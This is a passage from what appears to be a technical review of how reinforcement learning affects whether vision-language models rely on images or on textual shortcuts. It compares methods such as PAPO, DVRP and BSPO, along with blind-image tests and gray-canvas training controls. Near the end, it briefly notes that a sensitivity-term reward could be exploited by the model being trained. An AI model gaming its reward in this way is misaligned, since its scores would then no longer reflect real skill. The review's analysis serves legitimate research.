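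The sycophancy test can't detect this problem because the user's suggestion is always wrong. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that their evaluations were not exhaustive. A more complete test would include remarks that give the model a good reason to change its answer.

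## Whether shortcut use falls, and what it costs in accuracy

Researchers usually judge PAPO, DVRP and similar methods by benchmark accuracy. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model's answers depend on the image, or that the improvement came from training on images. Ye and colleagues test these two claims separately in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. Replacing the image at test time shows whether correct answers depend on it. Training a second copy of the model on blank images, then testing it on real ones, shows how much of the improvement required real images during training.

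Suppose training raises a model's score on counting chairs in photographs from 50% to 70%, and the trained model scores 20% without the photographs. The trained model clearly needs them. But if a copy trained with blank rectangles in place of the photographs scores 65% when tested with real ones, most of the improvement came from something other than training on the photographs, such as better arithmetic.

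### How much accuracy rises

Two other groups tested PAPO while developing methods of their own. The table sets their results beside those of Wang and colleagues, who introduced it:

| Experiments | Model and baseline | Baseline | PAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO, nine scores | 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 2.0 |
| PAPO, nine scores | 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 2.9 |
| DVRP, medical questions | 3B, GRPO | 67.5 | 70.9 | 3.4 |
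| DVRP, medical questions | 7B, GRPO | 70.4 | 72.4 | 2.0 |
| PGPO, seven benchmarks and a subset | 3B, DAPO | 43.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 |
| PGPO, seven benchmarks and a subset | 7B, DAPO | 52.7 | 53.6 | 0.9 |

PAPO leads in every row, by one to slightly over three points. Both outside groups were presenting competing methods and had little reason to tune PAPO carefully, so their results may understate its lead. A replication by a group without a method of its own would be more convincing.

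The table leaves out the DVRP paper's mathematical benchmarks because its scores for PAPO there don't look like new measurements. Gao and colleagues say they retrained GRPO, DAPO and PAPO, but on the six benchmarks that the DVRP and PAPO papers share, 33 of their 36 scores for these methods match the PAPO paper's to within 0.1 points. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely. When Ye and colleagues trained the same model three times on the same geometry problems, it scored 42.3, 41.9 and 39.8. Gao and colleagues probably took most of these figures from the PAPO paper.

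If DVRP's comparison uses the published GRPO baseline, it is uneven on these benchmarks. That baseline was trained for two passes through the data with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, while DVRP was trained for three passes without the penalty. In the PAPO experiments, removing the penalty alone raised the 7B GRPO model's average by 2.5 points. DVRP's total lead over GRPO on the shared benchmarks is 3.2 points.

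SIVA-RL's results have the same problem. All four of its baseline averages (47.92, 58.78, 52.40 and 55.01) match PAPO's to two decimal places, so its reported gains may partly reflect differences between the two groups' software and settings. Comparisons between SIVA-RL's own variants are more reliable.

PAPO, DVRP and SIVA-RL each report their largest gain over a trained baseline against the 7B DAPO run that collapsed, or against scores nearly identical to that run's. The collapse therefore inflates all three leads, including DVRP's 9.3 points.

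PAPO, DVRP and CPPO all use Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and draw on the ViRL39K questions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement across different models and data would be. The few results at 32 billion parameters, for VPPO and NoisyRollout, show leads of about one point.

### Ordinary models without their images

Gao and colleagues motivate DVRP with blind tests of 7B models trained by unmodified GRPO and DAPO. They replaced each image with a black or white one, or removed it entirely. The averages over six benchmarks were:

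| Model | With images | Blank images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 43.0 | not given | not given |
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO model keeps 94% of its accuracy without images, and the DAPO model is slightly more accurate without them. Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary training produces "blind reasoners" that treat images as noise.

The DAPO result is weak evidence for this. Its scores with images match those of the collapsed run on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, Gao and colleagues report 71.9, while the PAPO paper reports 75.93. Using the PAPO paper's figure raises the average with images to 56.5, and removing the images no longer appears to help. The result is also weak evidence of how DAPO usually behaves, because it comes from a model that had partly stopped working.

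The GRPO result conflicts with measurements by Ye and colleagues. On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, Gao and colleagues' GRPO model scored 40.2 with the diagrams and 37.8 with blank images. Ye and colleagues trained the same 7B model with GRPO, and its score on the same benchmark fell from 48.3 to 12.5 when gray canvases replaced the diagrams. The untrained model scored 8.0 with gray canvases.

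Differences in training data might explain some of this. Ye and colleagues trained on Geometry3K itself, while Gao and colleagues used ViRL39K, which may contain some of the test problems. But geometry problems often ask only for x and give the lengths only in the diagram, so 37.8% without diagrams is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues write that they "randomly replaced" the images. If some original images were left in place, that would produce scores much like these.

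Even reliable blind scores need a correction for guessing. Ye and colleagues use

retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the untrained 3B model scored 49.3% with images and 40.9% without, so it retained 83% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 37.7%, and the model retained only 27% of its accuracy above that level. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, retention was 85% before this correction for guessing and 66% after it. The MathVerse questions evidently contain much more of the information needed to answer them.

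Gao and colleagues didn't run the blind tests on a model trained with DVRP. If DVRP reduces shortcut use, that model's accuracy should fall further than a GRPO-trained model's when the images are removed. The evidence for related methods is less direct. Wang and colleagues counted perception errors by hand after PAPO training, and the SIVA-RL paper tracks the divergence that the method's own loss encourages. Neither measurement shows how many answers stay correct without the image.

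### Equal accuracy, different dependence

In medicine, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the untrained model, one trained by reinforcement learning on text-only medical questions, and one trained on questions with images. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and showed each model the correct image, a gray rectangle and an image from another question. The table gives percentages for two of the benchmarks:

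| Benchmark and training | Correct image | Gray image | Wrong image | Answers that changed with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, untrained | 54 | 44 | 45 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD, text only | 63 | 51 | 49 | 42 |
| VQA-RAD, with images | 63 | 44 | 46 | 29 |
| PMC-VQA, untrained | 50 | 29 | 25 | 63 |
| PMC-VQA, text only | 44 | 30 | 25 | 65 |
| PMC-VQA, with images | 57 | 48 | 44 | 55 |

The image-trained and text-trained models both score 63% on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. When gray rectangles replace the images, the image-trained model's accuracy falls by 19 points and the text-trained model's by 12. But the image-trained model changes its answer less often when given the wrong scan.

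Even a perfect model would often give the same answer when shown another patient's scan, because the correct answer can be the same for both, especially for questions such as whether the liver is normal. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret the 29% as a collapse in sensitivity to images and say that the other 71% of answers don't depend on the image. The accuracy figures also imply that at least 17 of the 29 changes per 100 answers turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with at least 14 of 42 for the text-trained model. The image-trained model's changes may therefore be fewer but more closely related to the evidence.

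The PMC-VQA results are stronger evidence of a shortcut. Training with images raised accuracy by 7 points when the model was shown the correct image and by 19 when it was shown a gray one. The training questions came from the same dataset, so the model probably learned which answers that dataset's questions tend to have. Chance is unlikely to explain a 19-point rise on 100 questions, but it could easily explain most of the smaller differences in the table.

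The models' written reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. In one example, the text-trained model received a chest X-ray and a question about whether the patient's liver was normal. It noted that such an X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. Across the four benchmarks, 70% of the image-trained model's responses included claims about what it saw. In 61% of those cases, it gave the same answer when shown the wrong image.

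### A shortcut test repeated after training

A video study comes closest to the missing test of DVRP. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) replaced the key segments of test videos with generated clips on a related topic that lacked the evidence. They kept the question and its options and added "None of the above", which became the correct choice, while the original answer became the shortcut answer. For example, if the original video showed a man picking up a cup and the replacement clip did not, "he picks it up" would now be wrong.

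As GRPO training progressed, the model chose the original answer more often on both the intact videos, where that answer was correct, and the altered ones. The gap between the two rates narrowed. Ordinary training therefore increased shortcut use along with accuracy.

Liang and colleagues also measured how much the video reduces the model's uncertainty by subtracting the entropy of the next-word prediction with the video from the entropy without it. This difference shrank during GRPO training, but that alone doesn't show that the model depends less on the video. If training halved both entropies, from 0.8 to 0.4 nats without the video and from 0.4 to 0.2 with it, the difference would also halve, but the video would still remove half of the uncertainty. The test with altered videos is better evidence.

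Their own method, Bifocal Self-distillation Policy Optimization (BSPO), shuffles 20% of the frames and measures how much each word's prediction changes. Like VPPO and PGPO, it uses this to redistribute the ordinary reward among words. In correct responses, it increases the reward for words that depend on the video, and in wrong responses, it increases the penalty for words that don't. It changes each word's weight by at most 20%. A second signal compares each word with advice that the model writes after seeing its own right and wrong responses.

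The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averages 65.5 on six video benchmarks after GRPO and 68.7 after BSPO. Without the video signal, BSPO averages 66.7. Liang and colleagues then repeated the test with altered videos. This time the gap widened during training, as accuracy rose on intact videos and the model chose fewer shortcut answers on altered ones.

This is good evidence that a signal based on altered inputs can reduce shortcut use without lowering accuracy. The evidence is stronger because the model is trained on shuffled frames but tested on generated clips, so it can't pass simply by recognising the alteration from training. It could still learn to choose "None of the above" whenever footage looks generated. A test for this would replace an irrelevant segment with a generated clip and check that the answer stays the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because the curves were published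 without numbers.

### What a drop under masking means

A model may lose accuracy on a masked image because it needed the hidden evidence, or because the masked image is unlike anything it has seen. Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, favour the second explanation for some of their results. They drew simple pictures of coloured shapes, some joined by arrows, and redrew each with one shape or relation missing. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 74.1% on counting questions and from 92.1% to 76.4% on questions about the direction of arrows. Accuracy changed by less than three points on the other five kinds of question.

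The researchers, who did the work for a university course, argue that the two large drops don't demonstrate grounding. They think the altered pictures were unfamiliar and that the model's internal biases then interfered with how it processed them. Their evidence for this is thin, because they didn't test unfamiliarity separately, and a redrawn picture with one shape fewer has no black patches or other obvious damage. But their caution applies more strongly to images full of black squares.

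A larger drop on masked images for a PAPO model than for a GRPO model wouldn't show that the PAPO model makes better use of the evidence, because it may have learned to react to black patches, which the GRPO model never saw in training. A fair test needs an alteration that neither model saw in training, or pairs of normal-looking images with different answers.

### Improvements learned without images

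Even a model that needs the image at test time may not have learned from images. Ye and colleagues demonstrated this by training the 3B Qwen2.5-VL on Geometry3K with GRPO. They kept the questions and changed only what accompanied them. The table gives accuracy on 601 test problems, averaged over three runs:

| Shown during training | Real images at test | Gray canvases at test |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 17.5 | 9.0 |
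| real images | 41.3 | 10.9 |
| captions of the images | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| no images | 31.2 | 10.5 |
| gray canvases | 30.0 | 10.4 |

The model trained on gray canvases gained 12.5 points, about half as much as the model trained on real diagrams. Both lost almost all of that gain when gray canvases replaced the diagrams at test time. For the 7B model, gray-canvas training recovered 78% of the gain, though this comes from a single run, with a 95% interval of 64% to 92%.

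Some of this improvement could come from formatting answers so that the grading program can read them, which the untrained model failed to do on 104 of the 601 problems. But on the other 497, gray-canvas training still recovered 51% of the gain. This training gave the model no practice at reading diagrams, so the model presumably became better at using what it could already read from them.

The researchers used plots of labelled points to find out which visual skills improved. In some plots, an arrow marked the point whose coordinate the model had to read. In others, the question named the point, and the model had to find it first. Each test item was a pair of plots with different answers, and the model had to get both right.

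| Training on Geometry3K | Reading a marked point | Finding a named point |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| real images | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| gray canvases | 45.8 | 42.7 |

Reading a marked point improved by about 14 points with or without real training images. Finding a named one hardly improved with real images, and became slightly worse with gray ones. (The two columns use different plots, so their levels aren't comparable.)

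In two longer runs of 400 steps with real images, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Accuracy at finding named points rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7% and 41.3%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. The benchmark scores alone would not have revealed this decline. It can't be attributed to longer training alone, because these runs also changed the data and reward and updated the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into features for the language model.

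Three separate runs on gray canvases each failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three runs. When all three failed on the same plot, they almost always gave the same wrong answer, often 1 when the correct answer was −1. Runs on real images made many of the same mistakes, so the training images can't have caused them.

### Reasoning, perception and attention

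These results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves reasoning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tested that idea with four models and 17 benchmarks. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it a detailed description of the image, written by a stronger model that hadn't seen the question. If the weaker model then answered correctly, better perception could have fixed the error. They also had the stronger model answer from the weaker model's description. If it answered correctly, better reasoning could have fixed the error.

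Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on benchmarks where better perception would have fixed more errors, and larger gains where better reasoning would have fixed a larger share of the fixable errors. This pattern held for the algorithms and model sizes compared.

The share of each kind of error is less certain. Each question had only two chances to count as a reasoning error but four to count as a perception error, because two stronger models wrote descriptions and the weaker model tried each description with and without the image. Lucky guesses would therefore inflate the share of perception errors, including on MathVista, where perception errors outnumbered reasoning errors for all four models. This bias matters less for the trend across benchmarks.

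Yang and colleagues also varied how strongly VPPO concentrates the reward on image-dependent words. Stronger concentration did not consistently bring larger gains on benchmarks limited by perception, so VPPO's higher average may come partly from better reasoning. The researchers recommend training the model's attention to the image directly, since VPPO's reward affects attention only through the words the model writes.

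Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve how a model uses images when the task depends on them. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model with GRPO to act in four simulated environments, including a frozen lake with holes and a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rate on the lake rose from 16% to 78%. The researchers then asked the model questions about still images from the environments, such as how many holes there were. Accuracy improved in all four environments, by up to 11 points, although training had not rewarded answers to such questions. Training the model to imitate 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment brought no such improvement.

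To locate the change, Zhang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract the answer from the model's internal activity. On the lake pictures, a probe on the vision encoder's output scored between 66% and 69% throughout training, while the score of a probe on a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. So the vision encoder supplied about as much usable information as before, and the language model used it better.

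The attention an average image token received also rose slightly with training, from 0.340 to 0.358 times what the average token received. Artificially increasing attention to the image in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement, so this rise may have contributed. The researchers chose the size of the artificial increase by searching over possible values, which makes the result weaker evidence than if they had fixed the size in advance.

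### Changing the task instead of the objective

Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model can't answer without finding something in the image. One plot contains eight labelled points, and the question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest. The lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In a second version of the plot, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer is 6. The question doesn't name K8, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate. The researchers call this skill "discovery".

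In a third of the pairs, the correct point moves in this way. In another third, a different point becomes the lowest, and in the rest the image changes but the answer doesn't. A model therefore needs both sensitivity and invariance to answer all the pairs correctly. DVRP builds these requirements into its objective, whereas here they come from the data. The program scores each response separately, giving half of the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. It never compares the two images in a pair, and GRPO is unchanged.

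Before training, the researchers checked that the questions required the image. Without it, the untrained 7B model got 133 of 46,080 responses right, or 0.3%. They then trained it on 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20:

| Training | Discovery, real images at test |
|---|---|
| untrained model | 42.5 |
| real images, 30 steps | 74.0 |
| real images, 100 steps | 87.5 |
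| gray canvases, 30 steps | 38.5 |

Over four repetitions, training on real images beat training on gray ones by an average of 35 points after 30 steps. When gray canvases replaced the test images, the models trained on real images scored zero. These results satisfy both tests for visual learning: the trained model needs the image, and the improvement disappears without real training images.

The gray-canvas run is a somewhat limited control because it earned almost no reward for correct answers, so the model had very little to learn from besides the answer format. Another control addresses this by keeping the real images and adding a caption to each question, from which the model could usually work out the answer. With captions, the model got 97–99% of the training questions right after 30 steps, about as many as without them. But its discovery score on images alone rose by only 12 points,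 compared with 32 for training without captions. Both runs included the images, but only the run without captions made the model depend on them for its reward.

The vision encoder stayed fixed in these runs, so the improvement again came from better use of the same visual features. The skill also transferred to questions not included in training. The 7B model's accuracy on the earlier test of finding named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. Its accuracy on tables and on plots drawn in another style changed by at most 5.3 points.

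To measure the cost in ordinary accuracy, the researchers mixed the new questions with ViRL39K questions and trained for 30 steps, keeping the total number of questions the same:

| Share of new questions | Change in discovery | Accuracy on unseen ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| untrained model | | 50.9 |
| none | −1.0 | 54.8 |
| one-third | +27.5 | 51.9 |
| all | +33.0 | 41.9 |

Training only on the new questions lowers accuracy on ordinary ones by nine points, with most of the loss on multiple-choice questions. Making the new questions one third of the training mixture avoids that loss and keeps more than 80% of the gain in discovery, but it misses the improvement of about three points that ordinary training would have brought. Each mixture had only one training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

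Some of those three points may depend on shortcuts, since a model can answer part of ViRL39K without images. Google's Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy on the dataset's open-ended questions when Ye and colleagues removed the images. Testing the models trained on each mixture with the images removed would show whether the one-third run lost useful skill or only some ability to guess.

Designing the task, rather than adding a sensitivity term, gives the model no unbounded reward to exploit and avoids having to decide which random mask hides the evidence. But someone has to build questions whose answers depend on a known visual fact, which is easy for a program that draws points on a grid and much harder for photographs. Ye and colleagues tested only coordinate plots as training material. They also didn't compare their data with PAPO or DVRP on the same model, or combine it with either method.
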